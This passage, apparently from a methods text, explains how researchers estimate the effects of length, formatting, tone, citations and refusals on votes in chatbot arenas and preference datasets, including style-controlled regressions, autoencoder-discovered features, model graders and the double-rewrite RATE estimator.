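Length has the largest effect, with one unit adding about 6 percentage points to the chance of winning an otherwise even battle. Its coefficient was 0.267 without formatting in the regression and hardly changed when formatting was added. The coefficient for lists fell by nearly three quarters once LMSYS included length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the earlier coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length.

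The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The rankings also depended on which attributes LMSYS controlled for. Claude 3 Opus came 14th when they controlled only for length and 8th when they controlled only for formatting.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort responses into five categories of tone. The coefficients were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. The last became +0.001 when the researchers left out length and formatting, but that change of sign means little. Each response gets exactly one of the five labels, so the differences in the five labels between two responses always add up to zero. The votes can therefore determine how far apart the tones' coefficients are, but not where zero lies.

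The same post gives raw win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers suspect that the second figure comes from users who asked the chatbot to insult them. The win rates are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so they are a weaker guide to raters' preferences than the coefficients.

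Arena still uses the method. It publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The company, then called LMArena, released the code as a package, Arena-Rank, which anyone can run on a public file of about 140,000 battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists changes to the steps before and after the regression. Since July 2025, Arena has calculated confidence intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap, which gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Arena also removes surplus copies of very common prompts (about 10% of votes), conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (under 4%), and votes from users whose choices look arbitrary.

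Arena last changed the regression in May 2026, after it had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. In the votes from these battles, Arena found that users favoured the response on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. It added a term to the regression for each preference. Anyone who estimates attribute effects from these votes needs the same-organization term as well, because users may have got used to the earlier model's layout.

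### The Compar:IA estimates

Zilinskas and colleagues had enough votes to measure many attributes at once. Their formatting analysis covers 137,113 battles among 116 models, and the table shows how the odds of winning change when each attribute increases by one standard deviation.

| Attribute | Fitted alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
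| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column covers only the 127,092 battles for which every measurement was available, and it caps extreme differences. On those battles, the estimate for bold text was 20.4% with formatting alone and fell to 11.0% when length and language were added. The figures for lists in the last column and code blocks in the middle one are too small to distinguish from zero.

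Every formatting estimate shrinks when the others join it, and those for headers and lists fall by about 60%. This is a sign of collinearity, which means that the attributes rise and fall together. For two standardized attributes with small effects and a correlation of $r$, the coefficient of the first when fitted alone is roughly

$$\gamma_1^{\text{alone}} \approx \gamma_1 + r\,\gamma_2$$

Suppose that bold text and headers each have a coefficient of 0.10 and correlate at 0.6. Each gets an estimate of 0.16 when fitted alone, because the estimate includes part of the other's effect. Fitting them together removes this double counting but multiplies the standard errors by $1/\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.6 and 2.3 at 0.9.

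With 137,000 battles, precision isn't the main worry. The harder problem is what the joint coefficient for headers refers to. The regression can learn it only from header use that bold text, lists and the rest don't already predict, and answers with many headers but little other formatting may be unusual in further ways. The combined estimate is sturdier. An answer that is one standard deviation ahead on all five kinds of formatting has odds about 44% higher according to the middle column. Multiplying the figures for attributes fitted alone would give 107%, since it counts the same votes several times over. (The researchers also tested whether kinds of formatting reinforce each other, and the main estimates moved by no more than a point.)

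The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety are the most robust. When Zilinskas and colleagues kept only the battles in which the site had drawn both models at random, the joint estimates were 12.4% for bold text and 16.0% for variety, close to the full-sample figures. The estimates for headers and length changed more, each to about 5%. Three alternative measures of variety gave estimates between 11.7% and 13.3%.

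This kind of stability rules out only explanations that some version of the regression included. A specific answer probably uses more distinct words than a vague one, and raters may be voting for the specifics. The researchers acknowledge this, so they avoid calling the attribute "richness of vocabulary".

For similar reasons, they do not interpret the table as a whole causally. Users may prefer formatted answers regardless of content, or models that give better answers may also format them more clearly. A model's average use of formatting correlates at 0.60 with its raw rating, which is consistent with either explanation. The model terms control for the part of this confounding that is constant for each model, which can be large. Adding them reduced the estimate for average sentence length from +23.7% to +2.3%. The terms do not control for differences between answers from the same model.

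The regression predicted 63.5% of the votes correctly with formatting and the model terms. Adding length and all the language measures raised this only slightly, to 64.2%. Both figures are for the same votes the researchers used to fit the regression.

### Rankings before and after adjustment

Adjusting for attributes with small coefficients can still change model ranks considerably. Ratings adjusted for formatting correlate at 0.985 with the raw ones, yet Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also included length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Many models must have nearly equal ratings, so a move of ten places can correspond to a small change in score. Arena now reports a rank spread next to each rank, giving the best and worst positions that a model's confidence interval allows. This spread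 is worth checking before interpreting a change in rank.

If the adjustment removed only bias, the new ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't involve votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale and covers 38 of their models. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with this index, which fell to 0.703 after controlling for formatting and to 0.635 after controlling for everything.

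Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though each drop could be due to chance. Together, the drops are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because many of the same models appear in several benchmarks. Agreement with LMArena's rankings rose slightly in all four comparisons, but these increases could also be due to chance.

The comparison misses some of the largest changes in rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's own form of style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but neither model was among the 38 that the researchers could match with the index. So there is no good evidence that adjusted rankings reflect ability better or worse than unadjusted ones. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing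 both rankings.

### Citations in Search Arena

The same regression can include attributes other than layout. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web before answering. The coefficients were 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations; the latter adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of winning an otherwise even battle. After controlling for the number of citations, answers that cited technology sites or community blogs did somewhat better, while those that cited Wikipedia did worse (−0.071).

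The researchers then read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia. The articles were often too long and general for the question, or the user wanted recent news. These examples suggest, as the regression output could not, that the coefficient may reflect a poor fit between source and question more than a dislike of Wikipedia.

A language model compared the claims in about 800 conversations with the pages cited for them. Citations that supported the claim they followed had a coefficient of 0.29, and those that didn't (irrelevant citations) had a coefficient of 0.27. The paper concludes that users don't distinguish between the two.

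That claim is stronger than 800 conversations can support. With that many votes, the standard error of one standardized coefficient is at least 0.07, and that of the difference between two is about 0.10. The true gap could be anywhere from roughly −0.2 to 0.2, so users might well favor supporting citations much more than irrelevant ones. An answer with many irrelevant citations also tends to make many claims, and users may be rewarding those. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. The positive coefficient for irrelevant citations is still worth taking seriously, since few users are likely to open every link before voting.

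Arena also found that style has a different effect in search. In August 2025, it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard while it studied this.

### Clinicians' votes and clinical safety

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) includes accuracy ratings, which arena logs usually lack. At least 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of 13 models' answers to medical questions, and also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy on a scale from −2 to 2. The winning answers were systematically longer, but about half of the longer answers got a failing grade for harmlessness, compared with 23% of shorter ones. However, harder cases may call for longer answers, and the models didn't all face the same cases.

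In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one 46.0% of the time. The paper treats this as evidence that preference is a poor guide to safety. But the chosen answer was strictly worse in only 4.0% of comparisons, so most of the 46% are ties:

| Chosen answer's harmlessness rating | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
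| Higher than the rejected answer's | 54.0% |
| The same | 42.0% |
| Lower | 4.0% |

When clinicians rated the two answers differently on safety, they had voted for the safer one 93% of the time, and when they rated them differently on accuracy, they had voted for the more accurate one 97% of the time. Some of this agreement may be a halo effect, because the same person voted and gave the ratings, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. Still, the results suggest that clinicians usually vote for the safer answer when they see a difference in safety, and that many of their votes are between answers they consider equally safe, where length and presentation can have the most influence.

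Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different groups of attributes predicted the votes, using a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, and a group they call surface features reached 0.588. The surface features include length, but also the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, even though an incomplete medical answer can be dangerous. All the features together reached only 0.731, far below the sum of the two groups, so the groups overlap heavily and the small difference between them doesn't mean much. This comparison doesn't show whether clinicians reward length as such, which would require the coefficient on length with the ratings for accuracy, harmlessness and completeness held constant.

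### Signs of a bad estimate

Readers can catch many faulty log estimates without redoing the analysis. It helps to look for a coefficient that changes sign between reasonable versions of the regression, or between two measures of the same thing. In one regression on the Compar:IA data, the estimate is +16.8% for a windowed measure of vocabulary variety but −26.3% for the simple ratio of different words to total words. A researcher who relied on the simple ratio would have reported that French users dislike a varied vocabulary, when the negative estimate arises at least partly from the ratio's link with length. If a study gives only one specification, readers can't make this check or tell whether the researchers tried others and left them out.

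Including text written after the vote can bias the estimated effect of an attribute, because that text can depend on the vote. On Scale AI's site, the conversation continues from whichever response won, so a count of bold phrases in the whole conversation would partly measure a result of the vote. Unless a study states where it cut the text, a reader can't rule out that the vote influenced the attribute and produced some of the apparent effect.

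The intervals also need checking, because most formulas treat every vote as independent, although one person may have cast hundreds. If the log includes rater identifiers, the analyst can resample whole raters instead of single battles. The Compar:IA release has no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues resampled whole weeks instead. The interval for bold text with formatting alone widened from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%. They note that resampling by week does not replace grouping votes by user.

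This matters more when there are fewer raters. On Scale AI's site, users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total, so no small group dominates. The public Anthropic dataset, by contrast, has about 339,000 conversations from 143 people. Suppose each conversation had produced one vote, everyone had voted equally often, and individual coefficients for bold text had a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating the votes as independent would give a standard error of about 0.003 for the average coefficient. But with only 143 people sampled, the standard error for the average among people like them would be about $0.2/\sqrt{143}$, or 0.017. That is about five times as large, and more votes from the same people would barely reduce it.

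## Finding unlisted attributes in preference logs

Experiments and the regressions above can only test attributes that someone chose in advance. But an arena log also contains differences between responses that nobody planned to study. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find these differences and check which ones predict votes. They applied it to seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding.

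### From response pairs to named features

The method first turns each response into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting B's embedding from A's captures how the two responses differ, but a person can't read the result. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from an internal summary, whose entries are called features. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few features can be active for any one input, so each tends to represent one recurring pattern. This autoencoder has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value $z_j$ is positive if response A has more of the pattern, negative if B does, and zero if the feature doesn't apply.

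Next, GPT-5 names each feature. It reads five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different samples. For each description, GPT-5-mini then marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values measures how well the description fits. The researchers keep the best of the five descriptions, and drop the feature if even that description's correlation could be due to chance.

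This test is lenient because, with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. A description can therefore fit a feature's general theme and still be wrong about many pairs. In the Arena data, the feature described as refusing the user's request is active in 16% of pairs, but a model that looked for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%.

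The last step brings in the votes, with one regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \Delta_{\text{length}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient, $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is the difference in word count, and $\gamma$ is the coefficient on that difference. The method uses the votes only at this step, so they can't influence how it defines an attribute. This avoids having an analyst decide what counts as a "warm tone" after seeing which responses won.

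### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call the attributes that differ within a dataset's pairs its measurable preferences, and those that predict the votes its expressed preferences. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, or both take a traditional one, you can't tell from the votes which view raters favour, and collecting more votes on such pairs won't help. This is the overlap requirement applied to pairs, and it limits every log study, regardless of which regression is used.

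The attributes that can be found in a preference log depend heavily on where its responses came from, as two of the datasets show. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, participants followed the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. PRISM's votes can therefore be used to learn much more about how raters judge refusals than about whether they prefer luxury options.

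Someone building a dataset can check which preferences it could measure before paying raters, because this doesn't require votes. If an attribute is missing, they can write responses that vary in it, as an experimenter would. But responses may differ in an attribute even if no feature represents it. The autoencoder found 24 distinct attributes in Community Alignment with 32 features and 72 with 128. Embeddings are also unlikely to register whether an answer is correct, however often that varies.

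### What the features predict

The paper reports each effect as a gap in predicted win rate between having more of the feature than the rival and having less, at equal length. A gap of −31 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%. It doesn't mean that the win rate falls from 50% to 19%. These are some of the larger gaps:

| Dataset | Attribute | Gap in points | Implied win rate |
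|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold text) | +19 | 59.5% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 33% |

The regressions control for length but not for which model wrote each response. As with bold text in the Compar:IA votes, some of Arena's +19 for Markdown probably reflects other strengths of the models that use it. Community Alignment doesn't have this problem because one model wrote all its responses. (Its raters do differ a good deal over prose and lists.)

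The refusal gap also depends on who was voting. The prompts where this feature is strongest often ask for sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and the voters are the people who asked for it. The −31 measures how refusals fare with those users, not with other people. In HH-RLHF, where people were recruited to judge responses, the preference is reversed.

To measure how much of the votes the features explain, Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same data. They used AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen battle that A won than to one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, averaged over five datasets, with 93% on Arena and 30% on HH-RLHF. On Arena, the features reached an AUC of 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so neither could predict most of what decides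 an individual vote.

The remaining gap may come from attributes that the search missed, or from qualities that are hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to separate the two, using records of which texts people had rewarded, such as accepted papers and upvoted stories. They searched for attributes in rounds and used the last round to estimate the value of those still undiscovered:

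$$\text{value still to find} \approx G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}$$

$G$ is how much the last round improved prediction, and $\mu$ is the share of its proposals that were new. If the round added 0.4 points of accuracy and a fifth of its proposals were new, about 0.1 points remain to be found. The formula assumes that searches find the most valuable attributes first, so the researchers add an allowance for rare but important ones. They conclude that describable attributes capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, maths, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. This suggests that some of what a reward model learns may never appear on a list of named attributes, although none of the evidence comes from chatbot votes.

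### The relabelling test

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the refusal feature could locate votes that make a reward model unsafe. They took the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a small reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on the benchmark's other questions didn't change noticeably.

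This experiment on training data supports the conclusion that training on those votes caused the reward model to score unsafe answers above refusals. Reversing the votes undid much of the damage. The experiment doesn't show why people cast them. They may have wanted the story they had asked for, or disliked being lectured. In either case, the reward model would learn to score refusals lower, and swapping the labels would correct it. As the paper points out, a model can learn an attribute even if that attribute didn't cause the votes.

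The researchers also recalculated Arena's ratings with the 1,000 votes reversed, which changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. The new ratings may be more useful for deciding which model to deploy, but they reflect what users chose less accurately.

### Why sustainability lost votes

The responses suggest that sustainability scored −34 in Community Alignment because raters preferred answers to the question over irrelevant advice about sustainability. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and was told to put sustainability first and consider renting. Another wanted help building a website as a beginner and got advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The irrelevant advice probably comes from the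 way the dataset was built, since a model told to express diverse values will bring them up whether or not the user asked.

The method is prone to this mistake because its embeddings cover only the responses. A feature can show that one answer mentions sustainability, but not whether the prompt called for it. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) makes the related criticism that such methods typically give each feature the same weight for every input. Movva and colleagues left out information about how the response relates to the prompt because adding it improved the average AUC by less than 0.01. Leaving it out is reasonable for predicting votes, but a feature can predict votes well and still have a misleading name.

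Reading the pairs behind a surprising coefficient can help explain it, as reading the losing answers helped explain the Wikipedia result in Search Arena. An experimenter could then test whether relevance matters by adding sustainability advice to answers where it is relevant and to others where it isn't. Without that distinction, a developer might train a model to avoid sustainability even when users ask about it.

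### Asking a model why a response won

*Inverse Constitutional AI* finds attributes by prompting a language model instead of training an autoencoder. Given a pair of responses and the winner, the model proposes principles that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to the pairs, and the principles that best reproduce the votes form a "constitution".

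To test whether a constitution carries information about preferences, the researchers reversed a set of human votes. A model judge agreed with 34% of the reversed votes by default and 61% when it followed a constitution derived from other reversed votes. On the original votes, a constitution made little difference because the judge already tended to agree with people. Different constitutions can also reproduce the same votes, so reproducing them doesn't show that raters followed any of these principles.

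Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest attributes from their method with the ten strongest from the prompting method *Inverse Constitutional AI* on each of five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of their 50 attributes significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of 50 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*. *Inverse Constitutional AI* produced broader principles and missed the Arena preferences for Markdown and for unsafe answers. This may be partly because, by default, it discards principles that apply to less than 10% of pairs, which could exclude explicit refusals. But each method found significant attributes that the other didn't, so an analyst looking for candidates could use both.

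When a model is shown which response won, it is easy to mistake its plausible explanation for the voter's actual reason. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 Arena votes and grouped its answers into 21 categories, which covered over 89% of the distinct reasons it gave. "Clarity" appeared in 48% of the battles, but almost any winning answer can be called clear. In a follow-up, 50 people picked the model's reason from a list more than 70% of the time, but they also knew which response had won, and the study didn't ask the original voters for their reasons.

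### When a model grades the attributes

An analyst can also start from a fixed list of traits and have a model grade every pair on them. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, did this with 40 traits on 10,000 Arena conversations. They report each trait's "strength", which combines how often the vote agrees with the trait and how often the trait applies. More structured formatting had the highest strength (0.17), followed by verbosity (0.16). Strength isn't an effect size, because a rare trait can have low strength even when it predicts the vote well. The more offensive response won about 87% of the time when the grader saw a difference, but the grader saw one in only 70 conversations, so the trait's strength was 0.005.

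Results like these depend on the grader. Findeis and colleagues also measured how models differ from GPT-4o on each trait. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.47 for politeness when Gemini 2.5 Flash graded and −0.22 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did, although both graders gave it 0.71 for bold and italic text. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, the attribute that best predicted Arena votes on maths and logic questions was plausibility when GPT-4o graded, correctness when Gemini did, and completeness when people did.

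How a grader's mistakes affect an estimate depends on what they are related to. Suppose that one response in every pair is more polite and wins 60% of the time. A grader that picks the wrong response in a random 20% of pairs would report a win rate of

$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 56\%$$

The gap between the two responses shrinks from 20 points to 12. Now suppose that politeness has no effect. The grader judges it correctly in 80% of pairs, but in the rest it names whichever answer it likes better, and raters choose that answer 70% of the time. The "more polite" response now appears to win

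$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 54\%$$

This grader is right in about 90% of pairs, since half of its lapses are correct by luck. It is more accurate than the other grader, but it produces an 8-point gap where none exists. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also found, in a simulation where models labelled the outcome instead of the attribute, that the less accurate annotator, whose errors were random, produced the smaller bias.

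TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that even random errors can push coefficients away from zero, rather than toward it, when a regression is logistic or includes several variables. Regressions on votes usually meet both conditions. If a model grades politeness badly while software counts words exactly, and polite answers tend to be longer, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of politeness.

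A sample of human labels can fix this, but reporting the grader's accuracy doesn't. The analyst draws battles at random, has people label the attribute without seeing the votes, and measures how the model's errors vary with the votes and the other attributes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two families of methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, that combine such a sample with the model's labels for the full dataset. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), labelling 5–10% of the texts is typically enough, which for 10,000 battles means 500 to 1,000. The correction removes the bias from labelling but not confounding.

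## Writing response variants that differ in one attribute

To test whether one of these attributes causes a response to win, a researcher needs responses that differ in that attribute. Changing anything beyond simple formatting means writing new text, which usually changes other attributes too, and random assignment can't remove those extra changes. What an experiment measures therefore depends on how the researcher writes the variants.

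### Tables, templates and separate instructions

A classic conjoint experiment avoids off-target changes by showing respondents a table instead of written responses. The table has a column for each option and a row for each attribute, and a cell might read "tone: warm". Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, notes that tables can lead people to weigh attributes one by one instead of judging the option as a whole, and that some people look at only a row or two. A more basic problem for chatbot responses is that someone who picks "tone: warm" from a table is giving an opinion about warmth, and may vote quite differently on a warm answer without ever thinking about its tone.

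Templates put the attribute into real text while letting the researcher control the wording. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalysed an experiment by the political scientists Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale, who wrote 336 arguments, one for each combination of 12 policy issues, 14 rhetorical elements and two sides. Each of 3,317 people compared four pairs. Since every rhetorical element appears in 24 arguments, one clumsy sentence has little influence on the estimate for that element. A habit of the writer is more dangerous, because averaging over 24 arguments doesn't help if, for example, appeals to authority are always longer than the other arguments.

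A language model can also write each version separately. Brauner's survey platform adds the chosen attribute levels to a prompt, and a model writes three to five sentences for each option. The researcher can inspect the texts and regenerate bad ones. The platform also saves every prompt, because the same prompt may produce different text later.

Two separately written answers can differ in almost anything, including their facts. Imai and Nakamura add that a model has learned which ideas occur together in real text, so an instruction about one idea can also change related ones. For example, a model told to give a politician a military career might also change the politician's education or family.

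Separate generation is still the right design for testing whether adding "be warm" to a chatbot's instructions would win votes. Users would get everything that the instruction changes, so the comparison should include all of it. But because the test measures the effect of the whole instruction, the developer can't conclude that warmth caused any change in votes.

### What a rewrite changes

Rewriting an existing answer keeps much more of it fixed. The researcher asks a model to change one attribute of the answer and nothing else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) calls perfect textual counterfactuals intractable and treats rewrites as approximations. For example, a rewrite meant to change only clarity may also change length.

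Models change a text considerably when they rewrite it. *CLEAR* (2025) examined rewrites of arguments and found that models shortened the texts in most collections by about 5% to 37% on average, but lengthened those in one collection by about 40%. The models also used longer words and shorter sentences, and made the tone of the English texts more negative. These rewrites weren't meant to change only one attribute, so the findings are useful for choosing what to measure but not for predicting how large the changes will be.

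Rewriting can also change the facts. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had models rewrite patients' accounts of their illnesses. Among rewrites of accounts in the more distinctive voices, 34% gave a numeric age that the patient hadn't mentioned. Answers based on the rewrites were 2 points less accurate for these voices, but the gap disappeared after the researchers controlled for facts lost in rewriting. Without that control, the gap would have looked like an effect of the patient's voice.

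More precise instructions help. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, compared a plain request to add or remove an attribute with a two-step method. In that method, a model first checks that the attribute really distinguishes the two responses and quotes the words that express it. The rewriting model then edits around those words. Two models graded rewrites of 50 response pairs from 1 to 10 for how well they made the intended change and left the rest alone. These are the average grades:

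| Grader | Task | Plain request | Quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Add | 9.38 | 9.60 |
| GPT-5-mini | Remove | 7.97 | 9.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Add | 9.44 | 9.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Remove | 8.43 | 9.19 |

Removing an attribute was harder than adding one, and the quotations helped most there. The high grades are less reassuring than they look, partly because GPT-5-mini also wrote the rewrites. He et al. print three examples of adding an attribute, and in all three the rewrite also changes something else. One was supposed to mention the source of the information, but it also corrected "FM system" to "FM systems". Another added a question asking the user to be more specific, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about the moon. In the third and most serious case, the rewrite was supposed to give the answer before the background. The original was a muddled reply about whether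 cattle can fly, which seemed to say that they can. The rewrite put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. A reward model's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the new version is clearer and more accurate as well as more direct.

### Rewriting twice

In *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) deal with off-target changes by making them on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of positive sentiment and has a positive response full of typos. If GPT-4o rewrites it as negative and also fixes the typos, as it nearly always does, comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with that of typos. RATE has GPT-4o rewrite the negative version back to positive, then compares the two rewrites. Neither rewrite has typos, so typos can't affect the result.

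Let $R(x, y)$ be the score that a reward model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. If $y$ starts with the attribute, let $y_0$ be the rewrite that removes it and $y_{01}$ the second rewrite, which puts it back. The two comparisons are:

$$\text{single rewrite: } R(x, y) - R(x, y_0)$$

$$\text{RATE: } R(x, y_{01}) - R(x, y_0)$$

If $y$ starts without the attribute, RATE adds it to get $y_1$, removes it again to get $y_{10}$, and takes

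$$R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_{10})$$

Averaging these differences over the $n_1$ responses that had the attribute gives its effect on responses of that kind, $\hat\tau_1$. Averaging over the $n_0$ responses that lacked it gives $\hat\tau_0$. The overall estimate weights the two by how common they are:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{n_1}{n_0 + n_1}\hat\tau_1 + \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_1}\hat\tau_0$$

Reporting $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_0$ separately is useful because removing warmth from answers that have it may affect ratings more, or less, than adding it to answers that don't.

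An example from Reber and colleagues shows how much a single rewrite can change besides the intended attribute. A response labelled negative apologized and asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o was asked only to make the response positive, but it replaced the request for clarification with an answer, and the score from the reward model ArmoRM rose by 0.031. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to be negative again, it kept the answer. The scores of the two rewrites differed by only 0.014, so more than half of the apparent effect of sentiment had come from something else.

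RATE was built for reward models, but the same idea works with raters. The experimenter shows them the two rewrites without the original. This takes twice as much rewriting but no extra votes, and rewriting is cheap (making both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews with GPT-4o cost about $60).

### The two assumptions and the planted typos

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and features $\xi$ that it may change (such as spelling).

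- Errors don't depend on direction. Whichever way the model rewrites, it draws the new $\xi$ from the same distribution. GPT-4o may fix typos always or only sometimes, but it must be no more likely to fix them when it makes a text positive than when it makes one negative.
- Errors add and do not interact. The score splits into two parts, $R = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_\xi(x, \xi)$, so that fixing a typo is worth the same in a positive text as in a negative one.

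The proof is short. The expected difference between the rewrites is

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x, 1, Z) + E R_\xi\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(x, 0, Z) + E R_\xi\big]$$

where $E R_\xi$ is the average contribution of the features that rewriting may change. It is the same in both brackets and drops out, which leaves the effect of the attribute.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute whose effect they already knew: whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect a reward model's score. They planted typos only in the reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. In one review with typos in 30% of its words, the first rewrite changed the opening from "It wsa great to see" to "Great to see", and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The second rewrite began "It was great to see" and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would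 suggest that starting with a vowel lowers this review's score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it estimates an effect of zero.

The full set of reviews showed the same pattern. As Reber and colleagues added typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of the original reviews both moved further below zero, while RATE stayed close to zero.

In another test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should be near zero. They selected about 9,000 reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The simple comparison was badly wrong. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted below it, while RATE's estimate didn't drift. In a third test, they estimated the effect of helpfulness. Its true size was unknown, but it should have stayed the same as they made helpful responses more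 likely to be complex. The estimate from the simple comparison grew, while RATE's stayed much closer to constant.

These tests support the method where its assumptions are plausible. Warmth and flattery are harder cases than the vowel test, which is especially favourable because GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it rewrites and there is no reason to expect a vowel to interact with them.

### When the errors do not cancel

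Some off-target changes appear when the rewriting model changes the attribute and disappear when it changes the attribute back. In another of Reber and colleagues' sentiment examples, a response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. The negative rewrite said "unable to", and the second rewrite restored the positive claim. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and then rose to 0.109. Because the rewriting model changed the claim along with the sentiment both times, RATE counts the whole difference as an effect of sentiment.

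A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose warmth has no effect on a reward model's score, but every rewrite fixes typos, which adds 2 points. Rewriting a response to be warmer also adds a helpful example worth 1 point, while rewriting it to be neutral removes any such example. An original response that scores 0 would then score 2 after a neutral rewrite and 3 after a warm one.

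| Original response | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| Neutral | 3 − 0 = +3 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| Average of the two | +0.5 | +1 |

RATE has removed the typos but kept the example's full effect. Its average is therefore further from the true value of zero than the single-rewrite average. It also gives the same answer for warm and neutral originals, which looks like confirmation. The only way to find the problem is to compare the warm rewrites with the neutral ones and notice the example.

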